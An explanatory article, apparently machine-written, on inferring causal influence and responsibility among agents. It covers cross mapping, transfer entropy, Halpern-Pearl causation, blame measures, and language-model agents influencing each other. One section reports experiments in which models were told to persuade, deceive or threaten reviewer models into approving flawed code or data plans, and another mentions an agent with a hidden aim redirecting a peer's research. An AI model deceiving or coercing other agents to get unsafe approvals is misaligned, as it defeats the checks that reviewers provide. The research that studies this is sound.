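*Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) revised this interpretation by allowing for delays. The *Paramecium* record gave its most accurate estimates for *Didinium* numbers 12 hours earlier, and the *Didinium* record gave its most accurate estimates for *Paramecium* numbers two days earlier. These delays make sense because predators reduce prey numbers immediately by eating them, but need time to turn food into offspring. At these delays, the estimates were about equally accurate in both directions, so the predators no longer seemed to have the stronger effect.

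Biologists already knew that *Didinium* eats *Paramecium*, so the experiment shows that the method can find real influence but not how often it finds influence that doesn't exist. The two populations also rise and fall with the same rhythm, and later studies found that a shared rhythm can produce false results.

### Shared seasons and strong drivers

Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, simulated two strains of a disease whose transmission varied with the seasons and gave the method 1,000 years of error-free monthly data. The first strain never affected the second, but the original test for convergence often indicated that it did. In simulations where the second strain also had no effect on the first, the test indicated one every time. Strains with similar cycles look like parts of one system, and a longer record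 gives better matches within the cycle whether or not the strains interact.

Very strong influence causes a related problem, which Sugihara and colleagues noted. If x drives y so strongly that y just follows it, x's record is enough to estimate y, and the method reports influence in both directions. Ye and colleagues propose using the delay between cause and effect to distinguish this case from real two-way influence. If an influence is real, the affected variable's record should be best at estimating the *past* of its cause. If x's record is instead best at estimating y's *future*, y is only following x. Cobey and Baskerville found far fewer false positives with this rule, although it missed some weak interactions and some in noisy systems. *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (2025) shows that the method can also make the opposite mistake, reporting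 two-way influence as one-way in some chaotic systems with a symmetry.

A larger comparison suggests that the problem isn't specific to cross mapping. Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, simulated ten years of outbreaks of two viruses modelled on influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Both spread more easily in winter, but infection with one changed the risk of catching the other in only some of the simulations. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two and assumes that half of the pairs an analyst tests really interact.

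| Method | Finds a real interaction | Correctly finds none | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granger causality** | 80.6% | 31.0% | 54% |
| **Transfer entropy** | 92.1% | 33.3% | 58% |
| **Convergent cross mapping** | 72.1% | 33.1% | 52% |
| **Correlation after removing the seasonal pattern** | 85.2% | 72.5% | 76% |

A positive result from any of the first three methods is therefore only slightly better evidence than a coin toss, even though Kramer and colleagues gave the Granger and transfer entropy tests the exact strength of the seasonal effect, which nobody would know for a real disease. The last method did better, but it can't show which virus affects which.

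Disease data are also noisy because many cases go unreported, whereas logs of artificial agents can be complete. When Kramer and colleagues removed the reporting noise, the methods tended to miss fewer interactions but find more that did not exist, so cleaner data would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Replacing one predator

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, used convergent cross mapping on artificial agents. Three predators chased one prey in a simulated two-dimensional space. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and could accelerate 33% faster, so a single predator could rarely catch it. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three earned a reward. The researchers compared three kinds of predator:

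- *Chasers* always accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other.
- *Spring* predators also pursued the prey, but simulated springs between them affected their movements, so they were coordinated by design.
- *Learners* trained for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent's critic receives information about all the agents' states and actions.

The prey were learners in every case. In ten test episodes of 2,000 steps each, the average reward was 1.85 for Chasers, 4.29 for Spring predators and 13.70 for learners. (The paper calls these figures log-scaled, but its statement that the learners earned roughly ten times as much fits unscaled figures better.)

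All three predators follow the prey, so their tracks would correlate even if they ignored each other. Such a correlation therefore could not show whether the learners' high reward came from teamwork. To test for influence, Barton and colleagues replaced one predator's behaviour during the tests with the motion of a double pendulum, which swings irregularly and doesn't pursue anything. They used cross mapping to look for traces of this motion in the tracks of the other two.

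One study found a strong influence on Spring predators, none on Chasers and very little on learners. It concluded that good performance alone does not show that agents coordinate.

From records alone, an analyst can tell that two agents' behaviour is related and which change came first, but can infer causation only by assuming there are no common causes. The intervention rules out the prey as a common cause because the pendulum's motion doesn't depend on the prey. Any lasting relation between the pendulum's motion and the other predators' tracks must therefore start with the pendulum. The influence could still pass through the prey, if the prey dodges the pendulum and the other predators follow the prey, but this would not be coordination. The result for Chasers suggests that this path had little effect here.

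The intervention provides weaker evidence about the learners in normal play. They had trained with teammates that chased the prey, so they may have learned to respond to a chasing teammate and to ignore one that swings aimlessly. Replacing one predator also tests only that predator's influence on the others. Researchers who can control an agent may not need cross mapping, because they could start several episodes from the same positions, vary only the pendulum's motion, and compare what the other predators do.

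*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018) proposed rewarding agents for the influence that cross mapping detects. The researchers expected that too high a target for influence would make agents react to each other and neglect the task, but they did not test the idea. The group later studied larger teams, hypothesising that the average influence between two predators would fall as coordination spread over more teammates. This would not necessarily mean less teamwork, since a predator that responds to five partners may respond less to each than one with two.

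### Agents that are still learning

All of these methods assume that the process behind the records stays the same. Learning agents violate this assumption because their policies change during the record. In Cobey and Baskerville's simulations, even a slow change caused cross mapping to find false interactions, despite the stricter rule about delays. With a strain's transmission rate fixed at 0.30 or 0.32, the method found at most one false interaction in 100 simulations, but it found 44 when the rate rose gradually from 0.30 to 0.32.

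*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tests transfer entropy on agents that learned to play either a public goods game, where each agent decides whether to contribute to the group, or a congestion game, where agents have to coordinate. The agents tried random actions at first and did so less often as training went on, as many learning agents do. Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired records of agents from separate runs. These agents had never met, so they could not have influenced each other.

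The standard test shuffles one agent's record many times and checks whether the real record predicts the other agent's behaviour better than nearly all of the shuffled ones. It should give a false positive about 5% of the time. But it gave a positive result for all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and for 99.95% of pairs in the congestion game.

Training time is the common cause here. Suppose A and B each cooperate at random, with probability 50% in the first half of training and 1% in the second. If A has just cooperated, it is probably early in training, so B is likely to cooperate too. Even after rounds in which B defected, B cooperates next with probability 48% if A cooperated and 11% if A defected. Shuffling A's record across all of training destroys this relation, so the real record looks unusually informative by comparison.

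Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies. The table shows how often each gave a false positive.

| Treatment of the records | Public goods game | Congestion game |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 99.95% |
| **Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds** | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| **Hold training time fixed in the calculation** | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| **Shuffle only within blocks of training time** | 5.25% | 5.50% |

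Shuffling within blocks works because an agent's behaviour changes little during a block, so the shuffled records keep the overall trend. When the researchers added weak artificial links between agents in the public goods game, shuffling within blocks found 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% when they held training time fixed. The untreated test gave a positive result whether or not there was a link, so its positive results were not evidence of influence.

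None of the remedies is reliable in general. When the public goods game had four learners instead of one, all three gave too many false positives, from 8.2% for dropping the early rounds to about 20% for holding training time fixed. Shuffling within blocks can also hide real influence that builds up slowly, because the shuffled records preserve slow changes. This matters for learning agents because one agent may influence another mainly by gradually changing what the other learns.

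Language models can adapt during a conversation without further training. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten models each propose a number so that the total would match a hidden target. The models could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. This feedback is a common input to all ten models, but it is also how one model's guess can affect the others. Riedl measured how well the models' current guesses jointly predicted later ones and compared the results with shuffled records. He did not claim any causal direction beyond the order in time.

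Riedl also varied the instructions at random. Groups developed stable, complementary roles only when each model had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Because the assignment was random, this is evidence that the instructions changed how the groups coordinated, but it doesn't show which model influenced which. To find that out, an experimenter could change one model's guess, let the game continue, and see how the others' later guesses differ.

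## From influence to responsibility

A hospital corridor is just wide enough for two delivery robots side by side, but a bed can't get past even one. Robots A and B both park there, so a nurse can't get a bed through and a patient misses an operation. If either robot had stayed away, the other would still have blocked the corridor.

Robot A has influence over the corridor in general, because sending A in closes the corridor on days when B is elsewhere. Whether A caused the closure on this particular morning is a question of *actual causation*. Whether A or its operator is *responsible* for the missed operation is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what they knew, what else they could have done and whether it was their job to keep the corridor clear.

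### Causes in a particular case

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. Nothing in the corridor case counts as a cause under this *but-for test*. Philosophers call such a case *overdetermination* because more than one event was enough on its own to produce the outcome.

The best-known remedy is a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and recent work such as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses that version. Given a causal model and what actually happened, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

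1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and W had kept its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In the corridor, moving only A or only B fails the second condition, whatever else we hold fixed, but moving both opens the corridor. The cause is therefore the pair of actions, and each robot's action is *part of a cause*. If it had taken both robots to close the corridor, each action would have been a cause by itself. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each action as a cause in both cases, because they let the analyst imagine B elsewhere while testing A.

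Now suppose the corridor has room for only one robot. A is faster, gets there first and parks. B arrives, finds the corridor occupied and waits outside. This is *pre-emption*, where one event produces the outcome before another can:

A in corridor := A sent

B in corridor := B sent, and A not in corridor

corridor closed := A in corridor, or B in corridor

The but-for test again finds no cause, since B would have parked there if A had not. But B never entered the corridor. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that nobody sent A, the corridor stays open, so sending A was a cause. Sending B was not a cause, because A was in the corridor and no fact that we may hold fixed makes sending B matter. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) sum up the idea as a but-for test conditional on something true.

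Whether each robot counts as a cause depends on the variables in the model. If the model of the two robots side by side has variables for whether A alone, B alone or both closed the corridor, each robot is a cause on its own. The analyst can hold fixed that B alone did not close the corridor, and then removing A opens it. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about.

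The definition can also give answers that most people reject. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, the victim would die without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. Halpern responds by disregarding imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern-Pearl account as the most influential, but also reports that counterexamples and new proposals keep appearing and that some philosophers doubt a single definition will be enough.

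Another of Halpern's examples shows that causation alone may not settle who is responsible. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, both companies are causes. If 50 were enough, the companies are a cause only together. If 80 were needed, only A is a cause, because A's pollution would have killed the fish without B's, but B's would not have killed them without A's. Yet the law would typically count B as a contributor. Halpern suggests that B can deserve some blame without being a cause, if B didn't know how much A would dump.

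### Beliefs, costs and groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a measure of *blameworthiness* in 2018. It compares an agent's action with an alternative:

blame = (P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | alternative)) × (N − extra cost) / N

The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, or the beliefs it should have had. We don't excuse a drunk driver who sincerely believed it was safe to drive. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. N, a number larger than any of the costs, sets how much they matter. If the alternative would have been no better, blame is zero. The agent's overall blame is the highest value for any alternative.

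Blaming each agent according to how much difference it expected its own action to make works poorly for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows this with an example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman believes that at least 10 others almost certainly will, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each was right that his own restraint would make almost no difference, so each gets almost no blame, although the group could have saved the fish.

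Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by agreeing on fines. The formula is the same, except that the extra cost now includes the cost of coordination. The group deserves little blame if the fishermen share no language, because the cost of coordination is then very high, but a lot if they could easily have met and agreed.

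Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the *Shapley value*, a standard tool for sharing costs and benefits. Suppose the group is assembled one member at a time. A member's share is the average increase in the group's blame when that member joins, taken over all possible orders. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the total blame, doesn't depend on members' names, and never lowers a member's share when their contribution to the blame of every group increases.

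In their main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, which fails because five members vote no. Member 1, who votes no, believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each member who joins in applying social pressure raises that chance by 5 percentage points at a cost of 100. Changing her own vote would cost 2,000. If all seven applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would rise by 0.453 at a total cost of 700. The published figures fit N = 5,000, which makes the group's blame 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

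The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Member's beliefs and vote | Blame of the whole committee | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3 points per member instead of 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 per member instead of 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
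| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the last row, a member who voted yes still gets some blame for the bill's defeat, even though her vote did not contribute to it, because she could have put pressure on the others. In the third row, pressure is less effective, so the group's blame falls, but the member's own share rises because her vote matters more when the group can do less.

Dividing the blame doesn't fully solve the problem of the fishermen. The group's blame can't exceed 1, so if the 100 fishermen are interchangeable, none can get more than 0.01. The method does add a large figure for the group. The philosopher David Cooper argued that collective blame sometimes can't be divided at all, just as no ingredient of a stew accounts for a fixed part of its flavour. Courts also sometimes avoid dividing liability, by letting the victim recover the full damages from any one of the liable parties.

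### How much room one agent leaves another

Beliefs and costs are hard to observe in traffic, where agents also have no neutral option, since standing still can block someone as effectively as moving. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how far one agent's move shrinks the set of moves that another can make without a collision. Let n be the number of safe moves that agent j has:

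FeAR of i on j = (n if i had made its default move − n given i's actual move) / (n if i had made its default move)

The abbreviation stands for *feasible action-space reduction*. A positive value means that i left j fewer options than the default would have. George and colleagues call this being assertive, and they call i courteous when the value is negative. A value of 1 means that i left j no safe move.

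Suppose agents 1 and 2 are in a single lane of cells, and each can stay or move up to four cells in either direction. Agent 1 has two free cells on its left, there is one free cell between the agents, and agent 2 has at least four free cells on its right. The default is to stay. If agent 2 stays, agent 1 has 4 safe moves, including staying. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has 6.

| What they do | Effect of 1 on 2 | Effect of 2 on 1 |
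|---|---|---|
| Each moves one cell away from the other | (6 − 7)/6 = −0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| Both move one cell to the right | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| Each moves one cell towards the other and they collide | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 |

In the collision, agent 2 gets the higher score because agent 1 had fewer options to lose. The default represents a norm, and changing it changes the scores. For example, on a road where everyone should keep moving one cell to the right, agent 1's move in the second row would score 0 instead of 0.17. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure to agents that move freely instead of from cell to cell.

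Like a difference reward, this measure changes one agent at a time, so it gives each of the two robots in the corridor a score of zero. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* instead replaces the moves of a whole group with their defaults. Suppose the bed has 4 safe moves with both robots in the corridor and would have 6 if both had waited outside. If the robots are side by side, removing either one still leaves the bed with 4 moves. If B is parked behind A, removing A opens one more cell and gives the bed 5 moves, while removing only B changes nothing.

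| Position of the robots | A | B | A and B as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0 | 0 | (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33 |
| B behind A | (5 − 4)/5 = 0.20 | 0 | (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33 |

An agent has *solo influence* if it reduces another agent's options by itself, as robot A does when it is in front. Robot B then has *mediated influence*, because it has no effect alone but adds to the effect of a group that already has one. When the robots are side by side, their influence is *coupled*, because only the pair has an effect.

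In a simulated crossing with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three pedestrians according to the individual measure and all seven according to the group measure. In 250 cases of each of three scenarios with eight agents, group effects were most common when agents forced their way across an intersection, less common when they crossed gently in one direction, and rarest when they moved at random. They also faded as agents got further apart. The aggressive agents started from random positions and the others from fixed ones, so only the difference between gentle and random movement is clearly due to behaviour. None of the agents learned or reacted to each other.

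### A causal model as a game

Some researchers hold a group responsible if it caused an outcome, and others if it had a strategy to prevent it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game, which they call a *causal concurrent game structure*:

1. Divide the variables into those that agents control and those that belong to the environment.
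2. Let the agents move in the order of the causal graph, so that an agent whose variable depends on another's moves later.
3. Let each agent choose any value for its variable, whatever its equation prescribes. The choice is an intervention.
4. Work out the environment's variables from their own equations.

In one example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. A detector notices it and signals to a driving assistant, which brakes. The driver and the detector move first and the assistant second. Each of the three has two options, so the game has eight possible outcomes. If all three follow their equations, there is no collision. If the detector stays silent and the others follow their equations, the car crashes, so the detector's signal was a but-for cause of the safe outcome.

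Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while everyone else follows the equations. The theorem omits a necessary condition, that no smaller group has such a strategy. Without it, adding a bystander to a group would make the bystander part of a cause. Neither robot can keep the corridor open alone, but the two can together. When A pre-empts B, A can avoid the outcome by staying away only if B also stays out, so the group needs to include B. In such cases, the analyst must already know which facts to hold fixed to apply the theorem, so it can't be used to discover the causes.

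The game shows what each group could still have achieved at every point, even after others had departed from their usual behaviour, whereas a causal graph shows only what depends on what. But the other agents' decision rules stay fixed, as in a post-policy intervention. The game also contains no utilities, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have wanted to prevent the outcome. It covers only one set of background conditions at a time and doesn't allow for chance or causal loops. *Dynamics of Causal Dependencies in Multi-agent Settings*, an earlier paper by Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, lets agents replace their decision rules as well as single actions, so a loan officer could, for example, stop deferring to a manager.

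### Whether causing it is enough

Suppose the detector fails and the car hits the obstacle. The detector, the assistant and the driver could each have prevented the crash by acting differently, so each is a but-for cause. But the assistant had no signal that anything was in the way, while the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of responsibility should reflect these differences.

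One argument for considering causal contribution alone is that other forms of responsibility normally presuppose it. It can also be calculated from recorded movements, without a theory of what a robot or a stranger believed. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* recommends using it to search large collections of traffic data, then studying knowledge and motives more closely in the problematic cases. An agent also can't reduce its causal contribution by deliberately staying ignorant of a risk.

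Repairing a system also requires finding what caused a failure, whether or not anyone is to blame. When a team of language models fails at a task, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This is a but-for test, so it finds no such step if two agents independently made errors that would each cause failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual steps and uses Shapley values to handle errors that interact. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

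However, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories in which responsibility also depends on foreknowledge, control and any duty to prevent the harm. George and colleagues mention a self-driving car that brakes hard for a child and gets hit from behind. The braking reduced the following driver's options, but we would not want the car to do anything else. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that agents are to blame only if they knew how to prevent the outcome, since they couldn't have used a strategy they didn't know about. That would excuse the driving assistant. It would also excuse agents who chose to stay ignorant, unless we judge them by what they should have known, as with the drunk driver.

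Duty is hard to avoid even in measures that leave it out. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two cars that meet at a snowy junction, where neither brakes and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The crash was certain as things were, but had a probability of 0.6 if only the second car braked, 0.2 if only the first did, and 0.12 if both did. The Shapley value gives these responsibilities:

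first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets more because it was better able to stop. But if its owner had let the brakes wear until they were as bad as the second car's, each car would get 0.32, so neglect would halve the first car's share and raise the second's. Adding the maintenance decision to the model would restore the 0.64, but then the modeller needs a reason to include that decision and not, say, the decision to drive in snow. The natural reason is that owners have a duty to maintain their brakes.

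Mu and Najib don't claim to measure moral responsibility, and their figures show why a penalty shouldn't be based on causal share alone. Causal contribution is the right measure for finding out what to fix, and adding foresight to it could hide a fault that nobody foresaw. Blame also requires foresight and duty, and someone has to assign the duties before anything goes wrong. Doing so matters most where many agents could each prevent a harm, as in AI teams whose members check less than a single agent would.

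## AI agents that influence each other by messages

Language models make it easy to test how one agent's message affects another agent's decision. A researcher can start many copies of the same agent on the same task, vary only the message that another agent sends them (the treatment), and compare the copies' decisions (the outcome).

### Requests that should be refused

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent can get another to approve something it should reject. In three of their five environments, a reviewer checks a request against written rules and has grounds to refuse it. The requests are a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, and a research report that must follow a preregistered plan.

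Six models made the requests: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Three models reviewed them: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Every pair went through each scenario about 100 times under each of four conditions. In the baseline, the requesting agent was not instructed to influence the reviewer. In the other three, it was instructed to persuade the reviewer with arguments, deceive it with false information, or coerce it with threats or penalties.

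Reviewers approved about 8% of requests in the baseline, 27% after an instruction to persuade, 39% after an instruction to deceive and 14% after an instruction to coerce. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| | Persuade | Deceive | Coerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data protection review** | +16 | +37 | −1 |
| **Code review** | +27 | +31 | +14 |
| **Methodology review** | +10 | +14 | +9 |
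| **All three** | +19 | +31 | +6 |

The other two environments have no reviewer. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time. Agents instructed to deceive got their preferred time in 70% of runs, compared with 3% in the baseline. Agents instructed to persuade got it in 36%, but another 35% of their negotiations ended without a meeting, so on average they did no better than the baseline. In the last environment, two AI researchers share a forum, and one has a hidden aim to redirect the other's work. The hidden aim made large shifts in the other researcher's work 21 percentage points more common, according to a language model that graded the sessions.

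The reviews have a design flaw because the comparison with the baseline changes both the agent's instruction and the length of the conversation. A baseline run ends with the reviewer's first decision, but an agent instructed to influence the reviewer can continue after a rejection, and the reviewer can reply up to four times. If a reviewer had an 8% chance of approving at each reply, independently of its earlier replies, it would approve at some point in 1 − 0.92⁴ = 28% of runs without any influence. Real reviewers probably repeat their first decision far more often than this assumes. In the data protection review, coercion came with the same extra turns and didn't raise approval, which suggests that extra turns alone have little effect there, unless the threats also made reviewers less willing to approve. A baseline with equally long conversations would separate the effect of influence from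 that of extra turns.

It is also unclear which part of a message changed the reviewer's decision. The instruction to persuade ruled out fabrication, but 57% of the resulting conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% in the baseline. The 19 points are therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not of honest persuasion. Threats nearly always came with arguments, so their effects are also hard to separate. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the reviews, but it won approval in 18% of its coercion runs, as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98%. Reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving, though an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its decision. Rerunning the same conversations without the threats would be a better test.

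### Being told to influence and trying to influence

The figures so far measure the effect of an instruction by comparing all runs that had it with all baseline runs. Since the researchers decided which runs got the instruction, nothing about the agents or the requests can explain the difference. This is the right comparison for finding out what happens when someone deploys an agent with such an instruction. But it combines how well an agent influences others with how willing it is to try. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs.

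The effect of an *attempt* is harder to estimate, because the agent decides whether to make one. Comparing runs that contain a threat with baseline runs can mislead if, for example, agents threaten mainly when the reviewer seems hard to convince:

instruction → attempt → approval

attempt ← course of the conversation → approval

The course of the conversation is a confounder, but it has no effect on the instruction, which the researchers assigned beforehand. The instruction can therefore serve as an *instrument*, a variable that changes the treatment without sharing its confounders. The instruction to coerce raised the share of runs with an explicit threat from 0% to 62%, and approval by 5.9 points. If it affected approval only through threats, the 38% of runs without a threat contributed nothing to the increase, so all of it came from the other 62%:

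effect of an attempt = effect on approval / effect on attempts = 5.9 / 0.62 ≈ 9.5 points

This is the effect in runs where the agent makes an attempt only because of the instruction. The table compares it with a simpler estimate, for which Smith and colleagues kept only the runs where the agent made the right kind of attempt and broke no other rule. All effects are in percentage points.

| | Effect of the instruction | Increase in attempts | Effect of an attempt, selected runs | Effect of an attempt, using the instrument | The same, corrected |
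|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | 19.0 | 93 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| **Deception** | 31.4 | 75 | 34.3 | 41.7 | about 36 |
| **Coercion** | 5.9 | 62 | 13.1 | 9.5 | about 6 |

The last column is needed because the instruction also affected approval in other ways. Reviewers approved 18 points more often than in the baseline when an agent was instructed to deceive but made no false claim, and 6 points more often when an agent was instructed to coerce but made no threat. The extra turns are one likely reason. The correction subtracts this excess, on the assumption that it is the same in runs where the agent did attempt to deceive or coerce.

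The estimate for coercion from the selected runs is more than twice the corrected estimate. The choice of estimate matters less for deception. The causal definition of deception requires that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim, so counting every false claim as deception includes honest mistakes. Counting only false claims that the agent later admitted to raised the estimate to 48 points, but the correction again brought it down to about 36. Deception has the largest effect and coercion the smallest by every method.

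### Who persuades whom

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary disagreement, where neither agent is told to win. It uses seven open-weight models: two sizes each of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered yes-or-no questions about common knowledge, and told sarcasm from literal statements.

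Two models first answer separately and explain their answers. If they disagree, one of them, the listener, sees both answers with their explanations and decides again. The researchers repeat each step ten times, so they can compare probabilities:

shift = P(speaker's answer, after the message) − P(speaker's answer, before it)

If a listener never calls a text sarcastic on its own but does so in eight of ten trials after the speaker's message, the shift is 0.8. The influence score averages the positive shifts, and a separate score records cases where the listener moves further from the speaker's answer. Most influence scores were above 0.5. When the speaker agreed with the listener, the listener's answers rarely changed, so being asked to decide again can't explain the shifts.

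Across the larger models, certainty, measured as giving the same answer in all ten trials, had a positive correlation of 0.61 with susceptibility to persuasion. Gemma 27B, for example, was consistent on over 97% of the sarcasm texts and had a susceptibility of 0.89. The correlation is only rough evidence, because its p-value of 0.036 matches a sample of twelve points (four models on three tasks). Certainty probably offers so little protection because it can reflect a bias toward one label instead of knowledge. Gemma 27B favored one of the two sarcasm labels, giving it in all ten trials for 92% of the texts, although that label was correct for only about half of all the texts.

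Model size didn't reliably predict influence either. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but the difference came mostly from pairs in which both agents ran the same model. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, small Gemma and Llama models were about as persuasive as large ones or more so, while small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

The listener mattered more than the speaker. Average influence scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 when grouped by listener and 0.10 when grouped by speaker. However, susceptibility isn't a fixed trait, as the researchers found when they changed what the listener could see in the sarcasm task:

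| | Normal | Listener's own first answer hidden | Explanations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 72B influences Llama 70B** | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| **Llama 70B influences Qwen 72B** | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Qwen resisted only while it could see its earlier answer and reasoning. In another test, the researchers swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS, so that each model received its own reasoning as if it came from the other. Llama then became harder to influence (0.43 instead of 0.58) and GPT-OSS easier (0.39 instead of 0.11). Both models gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written, whichever model it was attributed to, so the content of a message had an effect independent of its apparent author.

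Model size may matter more when agents interact repeatedly. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested populations of different models in naming games, in which agents try to agree on a name for something. The stronger model's choice took over, and within a model family, the order of influence matched the order of strength. The proposed explanation is that larger models stick more firmly to the name they have encountered most often. Because no name is correct, a consistent model can bring others to its choice over many rounds, even if consistency has little effect on a single disagreement about facts.

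### Following the majority

In a group, an agent often sees several opinions at once. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's choices and chooses again. The agent has no memory and isn't told to agree with anyone. The researchers also swapped the letters at random so that a model's preference for one letter wouldn't be mistaken for conformity.

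Let m be the share of agents who support the first option minus the share who support the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(first option) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the *majority force*. If 60% of a group supports k, then m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses k with probability 0.60, so the majority stays about the same size. With β = 3, the probability is 0.77, so the majority grows. A small majority therefore tends to grow if β is above 1 and to disappear if β is below 1.

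Complete agreement requires a stronger force β. Even when all agents support k, each has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing z, so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the force also weakened as groups grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still more than strong enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group size in the study. The more capable models generally conformed more. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

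Agents usually have preferences about real questions. To account for these, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) replaces βm with β(m + h), where h is the model's own leaning. The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. If the majority force is strong and the leaning is weak, a group has two stable states, one of which is the opposite of what its members would choose if they started evenly split. This was true for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

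Two stable states also allow a temporary influence to have a permanent effect, which the hard winter in the predator-prey model did not have. Agents with fixed opinions could push a simulated group from one state to the other. After those agents left, the others did not remember them, but the group stayed in the new state because each agent still saw the new majority.

### A model of social pressure

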